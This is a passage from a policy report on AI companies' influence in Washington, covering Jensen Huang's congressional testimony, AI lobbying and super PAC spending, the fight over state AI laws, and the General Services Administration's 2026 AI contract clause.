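Huang testified to two House committees behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, and to the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. He named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration, according to the House transcript reported in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026). He said of Trump, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service."

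Huang said he spoke to Trump a handful of times in the year before the Megaspeed affair became public, usually by telephone, and met Lutnick about as often. Few chief executives can telephone the president. Huang generally left the room to take Trump's calls alone, so no colleague could confirm what they discussed. He also said that he routinely deleted messages and could not recall whether he had deleted those with Trump or Lutnick. The government's copies may survive, since federal law requires officials to preserve records of official business.

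NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that House members pressed Huang about the $25 million Nvidia gave towards Trump's White House ballroom. Trump agreed to the H200 sales about a month after the gift, but Huang said the two were unrelated. He confirmed that the White House had asked for the money. He said the request had not come from Trump, but that he did not know who had made it.

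The gift is better evidence of influence than the stock trades. Nvidia knew it was paying for something the president wanted, and the White House asked for the money while it was making a decision on chip exports that was worth a great deal to the company. But Nvidia had pressed for access to the Chinese market long before the gift, and Trump had economic reasons to agree. Proving an exchange would require a message or a witness linking the request for money to the chip decision, and Huang's testimony provided neither.

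Huang firmly denied the most serious suspicion, testifying that neither Chinese officials nor Alice Huang had asked him to oppose tighter controls or to lobby Trump for chip sales, and that he had never discussed his conversations with Trump with her. He also said that no one in the US government had ever debriefed him about the relationship, although a classified memo about it had reached Trump and other officials months earlier, in May. If his account is right, the government gave the board its assurance without questioning him in a counterintelligence interview.

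### Criticism from both parties

Republicans objected mainly on security grounds. John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chair the House China and Foreign Affairs committees, wrote that Huang "needs to understand the very real threats of Chinese espionage". Republican senators were also angry about Lutnick's role. Democrats shared the security concern but also raised questions about money. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked about the ballroom gift, and Ro Khanna, his counterpart on the China committee, called for Lutnick's impeachment.

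Trump defended Huang again on 4 December, saying he saw nothing criminal in the Senate testimony. He conceded that Huang had perhaps deserved the rough questioning.

Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that lawmakers have also called for a law to toughen the restrictions on chip exports. BIS eased the H200 policy through a rule that needed no vote or public comment, so Trump could make the change five weeks after announcing it. If Congress wrote the limits into statute, a company that wanted them loosened would have to persuade a majority in both chambers instead of a president and a commerce secretary. But chips improve faster than Congress usually legislates, so a fixed performance limit could soon ban chips that no longer matter.

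Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and its chairman may subpoena him if he does not appear. The senators could ask him when Trump approved action against Megaspeed, and request any written order to wait. An order from Trump would make the president mostly responsible for the delay. Without one, Lutnick would have to explain why his department did not act for months after the first approval in May.

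## Lobbying, campaign money and the fight over state AI laws

Few chief executives talk directly with the president, so most companies rely on lobbyists. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires quarterly reports of lobbying spending. AI companies and their investors now also spend large sums on elections, largely because they disagree about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI.

### Federal lobbying totals

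Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, the most of any big technology company, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025.

The figures below compare lobbying spending by company for the first half of the year, in millions of dollars. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the second quarter for every company except Palantir. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, published Issue One's first-quarter figures. Palantir's figures come from Legis1, a legislative news service.

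| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Palantir | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Lobbying spending has grown fastest among the companies that make AI models and chips. Anthropic reported spending $720,000 in 2024, according to the database Legilist. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. OpenAI reported about $1.8 million for 2024, according to Ithildin, an anonymous online dossier, which is less than it spent in the first half of 2026. Nvidia spent seven times as much in 2025 as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Meta, by contrast, spent $26.3 million in 2025 and is on course for about the same in 2026. Palantir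 spent 27 per cent more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

Part of the growth in lobbying spending is probably defensive. A company has good reason to hire lobbyists when officials can stop it from selling its product, even if it wants no special favour. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, after which its models went offline, and that the government delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model.

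Published lobbying totals for the same company can differ. Issue One gives $5.3 million for Alphabet in the second quarter, while Axios gives $3.57 million for Google alone. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in that quarter, but their own reports add up to only $4.4 million. POGO probably added reports filed by outside lobbying firms, which could count some money twice because a company's own report should already include the fees it pays such firms. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from an Albanian news site, puts the three companies' third-quarter spending at nearly $6 million, which would be consistent with counting only their own reports.

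These are small sums for the companies. Palantir spent $2.08 million in the second quarter, about a quarter of one per cent of the $809 million it earned from federal contracts that quarter. Rising spending shows that a company is paying more attention to Washington, but it's a poor measure of its influence there.

### What the filings leave out

Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter, when Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The topics it listed include "DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy" ("DOW" is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon), as well as export controls, children's online safety, energy and the defence budget. It reported lobbying the House, the Senate and the White House Office.

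Anthropic's lobbying report does not give the company's position on any of the topics it lists, because the form does not require one. It also does not name the officials lobbied or break down the $1.56 million by topic. One entry reads "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which a company could write whether it wanted a law passed or stopped. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, writes that OpenAI spent $1.02 million in the same quarter to "stymie regulation", but a lobbying report could confirm only the amount, not the purpose.

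Many people who influence policy never appear in these reports. An employee normally has to register only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the company, so a chief executive can speak to the president several times a year without registering. Bloomberg Government notes that the reports omit "work done by advisers who avoid the lobbyist label". They also do not cover gifts such as Nvidia's $25 million for the White House ballroom, election spending, or formal comments on proposed purchasing rules.

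Outside firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Their clients included companies that build AI and many organisations that use it or worry about it, so the figure measures interest in AI policy rather than the industry's own lobbying effort.

### Hiring former officials

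Lobbying reports disclose some of the lobbyists' earlier government jobs, where they learned how decisions are made and whom to call. One of three new lobbyists in Anthropic's report was President Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025. Another worked at the Defense Department until the same month and then for a House Democrat. Legilist's list also includes a former chief of staff to House Republicans.

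A company that appoints a former official to its board does not have to list the appointment in a lobbying report. General Paul Nakasone led the National Security Agency and U.S. Cyber Command until February 2024, and that June he joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee. OpenAI said it wanted his knowledge of cybersecurity, which is a credible reason because foreign spies might try to steal its models.

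In October 2025, OpenAI signed its $3.5 million agreement to train staff at Cyber Command, Nakasone's old command. The law bars retired three- and four-star officers from lobbying the Defense Department for two years. The ban covers behind-the-scenes help with lobbying but does not prevent an officer from joining the board of a company that sells to the department. Nakasone was still under the two-year ban when OpenAI won the agreement.

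The sequence alone does not show that he was involved in the award. Cyber Command had an obvious reason to train its staff on ChatGPT, the best-known product of its kind, and $3.5 million is a small contract for OpenAI. The command's records could show who suggested the training and whether it considered other suppliers.

His appointment could also influence officials who had no dealings with him. De Chiara and Schwarz's model suggests that serving officers may favour AI companies after seeing a former commander join the board of one. But an officer who hopes for such a job could instead try to impress companies by being a demanding customer. A single appointment cannot show which effect is stronger, so a study would have to compare the decisions of officials who later joined AI companies with those of colleagues who did not.

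### The attempt to override state AI laws

Congress has passed little AI regulation, so states have written many of the rules that AI companies most want to shape. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal AI safety rules to replace the state laws.

In the Senate, a budget bill may contain only provisions that affect spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who supported the moratorium, therefore tied it to federal broadband money. A state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

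In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it as "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a national rule requiring developers to disclose how they test their models. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had already asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors later did the same.

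Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, represented Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium on state AI laws with Senator Ted Cruz but then abandoned it, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The vote is strong evidence that the companies could not get what they wanted from Congress at that point, but not that 99 senators opposed preemption in principle. The moratorium was going to fail by the time they voted, so its supporters gained nothing by defending it, and some senators wanted a national standard before preempting state laws.

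Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence authorisation bill, but congressional leaders left preemption out. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed the executive order that David Sacks, who had kept stakes in technology start-ups, had argued for. The order had three main parts:

- The Justice Department was to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
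- The Commerce Department was to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some broadband money.
- White House advisers were to propose a federal law to override state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety and some other subjects.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. To block one, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution, for example by unduly burdening trade between states, or that it conflicts with an existing federal law. The second argument is difficult because few federal AI statutes exist. But the threat of a lawsuit or of losing money may discourage a legislature even if the task force would lose in court.

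The companies would be much safer with an act of Congress. In July 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were spending on the elections to block state rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. Members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October, and POGO reports that about half aim to reduce harms from AI. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of a national override would have to start again with the new members.

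The federal rules that might replace state laws remain largely voluntary. The Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI backed the June 2026 executive order, which set up a voluntary framework, and worked on it with the White House. If the task force defeated the state laws before Congress passed its own, developers would be bound mainly by general laws on fraud, contracts and liability.

### The AI super PACs

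A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give any to candidates. The largest AI group, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs that opposes strict state regulation. Its main early backers were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The money came from people and firms connected with OpenAI, not from the company itself, though critics often call the group OpenAI's super PAC.

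The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic has given the network's organisation Public First Action $40 million in two payments, the second in July 2026, according to Earle's *New York Post* article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026). The $40 million is about six times what the company spent on federal lobbying from January 2025 through June 2026.

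Sledge tracked the two networks' spending through federal election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City.

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written a bill to regulate AI. Leading the Future spent against him, while groups linked to Anthropic spent $10 million supporting him, according to Earle. If the $21.3 million includes that sum, the two sides spent almost the same amount. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another Democratic assemblyman.

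The result suited Leading the Future, but it is hard to tell how much its advertising contributed. Lasher might have won anyway, and spending in support of Bores could have cancelled out much of the effect. Polls taken before and after the main advertisements would be better evidence than the final result. Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Other legislators could still decide not to write AI bills for fear of facing millions of dollars of advertising, in which case the money would have influenced policy even if it changed no election result.

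The groups were more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash across its network. It had also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, since reports that name only an intermediary can hide the final recipient. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's questions.

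Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, and so did the groups' largest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $250 million. Their candidates won all the safe races, but most of the money the groups spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. Super PACs often support safe candidates so that they can later point to a high success rate, and a member of Congress may be grateful even for help that he or she did not need. White's total includes the cryptocurrency money, so it does not show how the AI groups did on their own.

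Public First has an interest in attributing the results to voters' views on AI. But Democrats also won enough seats to have subpoena power in the next Congress, so a bad year for Republicans could explain many of these losses. A fairer test would compare Republicans backed by AI money with Republicans without it in equally close districts.

### What policy experts worried about in 2024

Elections and lobbying leave public records, but other kinds of influence may leave none. Wei and colleagues also asked their 17 experts how industry influences policy. They used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has prepared questions but can follow up on the answers, and then counted how many interviews raised each channel of influence:

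- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider (15 interviews);
- advocacy, which includes lobbying (13);
- academic capture, for example by funding researchers (10);
- information management, such as choosing what to share with officials (9);
- officials' deference to people of high status in the industry (7);
- influence over the media (7).

Agenda-setting could explain an outcome like the June 2026 order. If companies persuade officials that the choice is between a voluntary framework and losing to China, officials may never seriously consider a mandatory rule. No lobbying report would record this kind of influence, but persuasion is also a normal part of politics.

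The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Experts might often mention a visible practice and overlook a more powerful private one. Seventeen people are too few for the difference between 10 mentions and 9 to mean much. The researchers also chose experts whose work had already led them to think about AI policy, and a different group, such as congressional staff who had changed a bill after meeting a company, might give other answers. The interviews predate Leading the Future and most of the growth in lobbying by Anthropic and OpenAI.

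### Two opposite charges of capture

Critics think the industry's political spending is meant to prevent regulation. Tech Oversight writes that the industry's "only path to winning is to buy the referees". Issue One (2026) accuses Meta of trying to insert a clause into a children's online safety bill that would have given the industry complete legal immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. These groups see the moratorium as an attempt to remove state protections before Congress has agreed on anything better, which would be corrosive capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms.

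The companies mainly respond that complying with 50 sets of state rules is costly, especially for small firms that cannot afford a lawyer for each state. This is a good argument for one national standard, but a weaker one for the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed the state rules for ten years without providing that standard. The companies can also point out that the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously and that many of the candidates they backed lost. Their critics can reply that the president gave the companies part of what they wanted five months after the Senate vote.

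In October 2025, David Sacks made the opposite charge, accusing Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a wave of state regulation that hurt start-ups. His theory that a well-funded company accepts rules because smaller rivals will find them harder to follow resembles Stigler's. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle much the same: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

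Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic endorsed, places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties therefore fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors, all of which can pay for compliance. This makes Anthropic's support hard to explain as an attempt to stop start-ups, though a growing company might still worry about crossing the threshold.

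A subtler charge, which is harder to answer, is that Anthropic benefits from a law that requires what it already does, because it bears almost no new cost while a competitor with different methods has to change. Anthropic may be seeking that advantage deliberately, or it may have adopted the practices because it thinks they are necessary and want others to adopt them for the same reason. Comparing each company's practices before the law with the law's requirements would show who had to change, but not Anthropic's motive.

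The size of Anthropic's spending fits both explanations. The company gave Public First $40 million and lobbied more as its conflict with the administration grew, as the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* also describes. A company would spend like this if it sincerely feared dangerous AI, wanted an advantage, or needed protection from hostile officials. Anthropic had not gained much favour with the federal government, which excluded it from Pentagon work and later imposed export controls on it.

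Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big companies are the "father of the regulations" and do not need to take them over. This is a useful warning when companies help write a rule from the start, because critics have no earlier policy to compare it with and can only measure it against the public interest. But a company's role in writing a rule does not prove that the rule is bad for everyone else.

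Large AI companies are spending against each other over regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the pro-regulation group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but Anthropic's $40 million shows that this is wrong, and POGO itself notes that some companies favour more oversight. Anyone alleging capture therefore needs to name the companies and the rule. This would be much easier if Congress required companies to state in their lobbying reports whether they supported or opposed each bill.

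## The contract clause for AI and the companies that commented on it

Public comments on a proposed rule show a company's position, which lobbying reports don't have to disclose. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) twice asked for comments on a contract clause for federal AI purchases. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and several trade associations responded, so outsiders can compare what they asked for with what GSA did.

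### The White House memoranda

The clause carries out instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires them to publish an annual list of those uses. M-25-22 covers purchases and directs agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

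In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis, and it must be ideologically neutral. In December OMB issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, on how agencies should apply these principles. Vendors must list inappropriate uses, let users report answers that violate the principles, and give agencies enough documentation to assess a model's risks. In October 2026 the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on applying the principles to its own purchases, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

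Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors largely evaluate themselves. OMB set no minimum level of detail for the documentation, so a vendor can comply with a general summary. M-25-22 requires independent evaluation. The December memorandum, M-26-04, does not mention this requirement but supplements M-25-22, so it should still apply, though an agency in a hurry could easily overlook it. Hickok also criticises OMB for telling agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", because most leading AI developers already had contracts.

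### Three versions of the clause

GSA released a draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. It planned to add the clause to its catalogue contracts in a routine update and gave companies two weeks to comment, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*. After companies asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and left the clause out of that update. Some of the criticism came from outside the industry, including from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, which argued in its comment, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that the draft would undermine its own objectives and Trump's AI policy.

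GSA published the second draft on 17 June in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. GSA announced the final text on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts.

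| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign models | banned | contractor must reduce risks of foreign control | same approach, with exceptions for fully open models |
| Other companies in the supply chain | contractor answers for all of them | duties depend on each company's role | duties apply only to those that handle government data |
| Neutrality | "unbiased AI principles" | the same principles | "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
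| Suspension | until the vendor fixes performance problems | the same | at any time |
| Vendor's share of the cost of removing a failed model | all reasonable costs | capped | at most 25% of the order |

### Data and permitted uses

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government ownership of everything its staff entered into an AI system and everything the system produced for them. Companies kept their underlying models but could not train them on this data. They also had to let agencies export the data in open formats, which would make it easier to change suppliers.

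Suppliers worried about losing ownership of their material. If a legal publisher sold an agency a chatbot that quoted its case summaries, the agency could have argued that it owned the quoted passages as "outputs". PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the June draft's better protection for contractors' intellectual property but wanted the government's ownership narrowed further. Under the final clause, outputs exclude a contractor's "background data", which includes reference materials the contractor already had or developed independently, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

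GSA also strengthened one protection for the government. The March draft let companies keep technical records that contained no "government usage context", but did not define the phrase. At the July session, Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who warned about the one-dollar deals, proposed testing whether a record comes from government use, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether several records together could reveal this even if none does alone. The final definition is nearly the same. For example, a sharp rise over a week in the number of questions an office asks a chatbot could reveal that its staff are preparing something, even though the number for a single day may be harmless.

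The most contentious provision of the March draft gave agencies a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited an AI system from refusing a task because of the company's own policies, though the company did not have to retrain its model. The draft would have given civilian agencies much of what Defense Secretary Hegseth had demanded from Anthropic. Holland & Knight (2026) dates the first version to January, before the break with Anthropic, so GSA's work on the clause was not simply a reaction to that dispute. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, however, presents the draft as following the dispute.

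GSA narrowed the licence in its June draft, a change that PSC welcomed. The change did not affect the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth had ordered for Pentagon contracts. But the final clause gave agencies a new power to suspend a model at any time, so a company whose model refuses a task could lose the work even if the refusal did not break its contract.

### Disclosure

The March draft required contractors to tell the agency about every AI system they used to perform a contract. Systems also had to summarise the steps between a question and an answer, and identify which model had handled the request.

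The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that make a significant share of GSA's contract sales. It argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a contractor using another company's model cannot force that company to disclose the intermediate steps. It also feared that broad wording would discourage contractors from using AI at all.

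The final clause applies only when the government is buying AI. It normally does not cover a contractor's internal use, so a company does not have to report using a chatbot to draft its invoices. But a consultant could also use AI to write a report for an agency without disclosing it under the clause, unless the contracting officer decided otherwise.

Contractors covered by the clause must report a material violation within 72 hours. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. An agency should therefore learn about a harmful update if the vendor recognises the harm. The June draft had already exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documentation, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

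### Open-source and foreign models

The ban on foreign AI that GSA proposed in March also covered components, and many AI products contain software written in several countries. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* lists the ban among the main causes of industry criticism. In its June revision, GSA replaced the ban with a requirement to manage the risks of foreign control.

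The June draft created a different problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters for anyone to download. The draft required contractors to pass many of their duties on to a model's developer. But an agency can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending the developer any data, and the developer may not know that the agency is using it.

According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Nvidia argued that the draft would exclude open models from government contracts because their publishers could not comply. It wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia also cited a letter it had signed with more than 230 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, in support of open-weight models. PSC likewise asked GSA to address duties PSC considered unworkable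 for developers of such models. Microsoft was also concerned about how the draft would treat open models and companies that provide models built by others.

Palantir, which offers its customers other companies' models, went further and asked GSA to withdraw the proposal. It said that holding a platform responsible for models it does not control was "fundamentally flawed and irrational." It also claimed that GSA had no independent authority to make such a rule for the whole government.

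GSA adopted Nvidia's principle, so only subcontractors that handle government data now take on the contractor's duties. Nvidia got only part of what it wanted on foreign control. Contractors need not pass those requirements down for a fully open model, whose developer publishes its code and training data as well as its parameters, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. The distinction has a security reason, because inspecting the training data gives a better chance of finding deliberately harmful material than having only the parameters.

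Palantir did not get the withdrawal it wanted, and the main contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause. Palantir is right that it cannot inspect or retrain every model on its platform, but it chooses which models to offer, and the agency may have no contract with their developers. GSA responded by requiring contractors to use "best efforts" when vetting subcontractors, so Palantir must choose carefully but does not have to guarantee another company's model.

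### Neutrality

The March draft barred systems from favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". A vendor that failed to follow the unbiased AI principles could lose its contract and have to pay to remove its model. The government could test models with its own questions and keep those questions secret.

Agencies can test a model's accuracy more easily than its neutrality. They can compare its answers with known facts, but people disagree about what a neutral answer on immigration would be. Hickok's organisation and other civil society groups told OMB that Grok violated the principles, and agencies kept using it. Officials can use a vague rule to reward or punish vendors by enforcing it against some and not others.

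Companies and civil liberties groups objected to the principles. The final clause dropped the language on partisan judgements and most references to the principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models give accurate and objective answers and acknowledge uncertainty.

Tillipman's response to the changes was "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thinks they reflect how unworkable the requirement was, although Trump's order still limits what GSA can remove. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more cautious because the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she found unclear. She worried that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company behind the model. GSA could reduce this danger by publishing its criteria, even if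 it kept the test questions secret so that companies could not train their models to pass.

### A deviation instead of a full rule

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", an instruction to its contracting officers to depart from the agency's published regulation for a class of contracts. The officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation, according to Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*.

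In full rulemaking, an agency must publish its proposal, invite comments and consider them before it issues a final rule. It normally also explains how it dealt with the main objections, so courts and the public can check its response. GSA invited comments on the clause twice, but had not committed to formal rulemaking when it did so. It has promised another comment period before it makes the clause permanent. By then, companies will already have adapted to the clause, and GSA may be reluctant to make large changes.

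GSA also said it did not expect to publish line-by-line changes to its regulation. Koses suggested that readers use AI tools to compare the texts. A comparison would show what changed but not whose comment persuaded GSA. The agency told Will (2026) only that it was "thoughtfully integrating stakeholder feedback" (*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

### Who gives regulators evidence

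Companies may influence rules by giving regulators more technical information than the regulators can check or anyone else can match. Scholars call this information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing attachments shorter than two pages, mass campaigns and files they could not analyse.

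The researchers used a language model to find the sources each comment cited. They tested it on about a hundred comments they had labelled by hand. It found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on the format, and at least 80 per cent of what it extracted was correct. They then sorted the sources into research, law, government material and websites, and grouped the commenters into six types.

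Businesses' comments contained less evidence than other groups' comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a small number of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

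That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns what commenters supply, not what changes an official's mind. A company may influence a rule by explaining how its product works, without citing anything, and Nvidia's best argument needed no citation. The sample also mostly represents organisations, because individuals wrote about 80 per cent of the comments that the researchers removed for being too short.

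Research on the effects of comments is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite studies by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe a study of 854 rules in which Love found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a company's comment to protect itself in court and still reject the request.

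### Telling expertise from undue influence

*GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that GSA's final text includes changes industry groups had requested. This alone does not show undue influence, because suppliers know things about AI products that GSA needs to know. A better test is whether each change served the clause's purpose of protecting government data, and whether someone with nothing to gain from the change can check the argument for it.

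Nvidia's request does well on both counts. Nvidia had a commercial interest because it sells chips to people who run open models, but anyone can verify that the publisher of a downloaded model need not receive the user's data, so imposing data duties on that publisher would not protect the data. The case against the unbiased AI principles is also stronger because it was raised by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other civil society groups, which had no products to sell to GSA.

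The limit on removal costs is harder to judge because it directly benefits suppliers. Suppose a vendor fails on a $2 million order and removing its model costs the agency $800,000. The vendor pays at most $500,000, and taxpayers pay at least $300,000. Companies could argue that without the limit they would charge more or not bid. Comparing bids for similar contracts with and without the limit would show whether taxpayers get lower prices in exchange for the risk.

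GSA's rejection of Palantir's main request is some evidence of independence, but companies may ask for more than they expect to get. The comments also don't cover private conversations. GSA could make its decisions easier to judge by publishing its reason for each major change and a list of its meetings about the clause.

### What the public and auditors can find out

The clause requires contractors to be able to show that they vetted their subcontractors and that those subcontractors accepted the required terms. An auditor with access to the contract file could check this evidence, compare a vendor's notices about changes to its model with the government's own tests, and find out whether an agency kept using a model after learning that it had become less reliable.

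The public will see much less, because vendors send these notices to the contracting officer. The March draft also barred the government from releasing a contractor's confidential documentation unless the law required it. Hickok found in March 2026 that the main government website did not list which models or versions xAI and OpenAI supplied. Users' complaints usually go to the vendor, so a journalist can't easily find out whether several agencies have had the same problem.

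OMB's annual lists of AI uses could fill part of this gap. At the start of 2025, agencies reported 2,133 uses, excluding military and intelligence work. The government published none of the next year's lists by the November 2025 deadline, and the combined list was still incomplete in March 2026.

The clause also applies only to a supplier's conduct after it has won a contract. Suppliers do not have to disclose their contacts with officials, and agencies do not have to explain why they chose a particular model. Hickok's organisation has proposed a public register of the AI systems agencies buy. If the register included contract numbers, readers could look up how each supplier won the work and whether its competitors could bid.

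## Who can check the contracts and the ties, and what they have done

A register would let readers see how a supplier won its work, but they could do little about an unfair award themselves. Competitors can challenge the award, auditors and inspectors can examine it, prosecutors can bring charges, and Congress can call witnesses. Many of these checks depend either on a company willing to challenge the government, its customer, or on officials whom the president can dismiss.

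### Bid protests

A bid protest is a company's formal challenge to how an agency offered or awarded a contract. The company can take it to the agency itself, to the Court of Federal Claims, or to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO decides within 100 days. If the company files there soon enough after an award, the agency must normally stop work on the contract until GAO decides. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies almost always comply. In fiscal 2024, GAO upheld 16 per cent of the protests it decided on their merits, but about half of all protesters got some relief, usually because the agency corrected the problem before GAO ruled.

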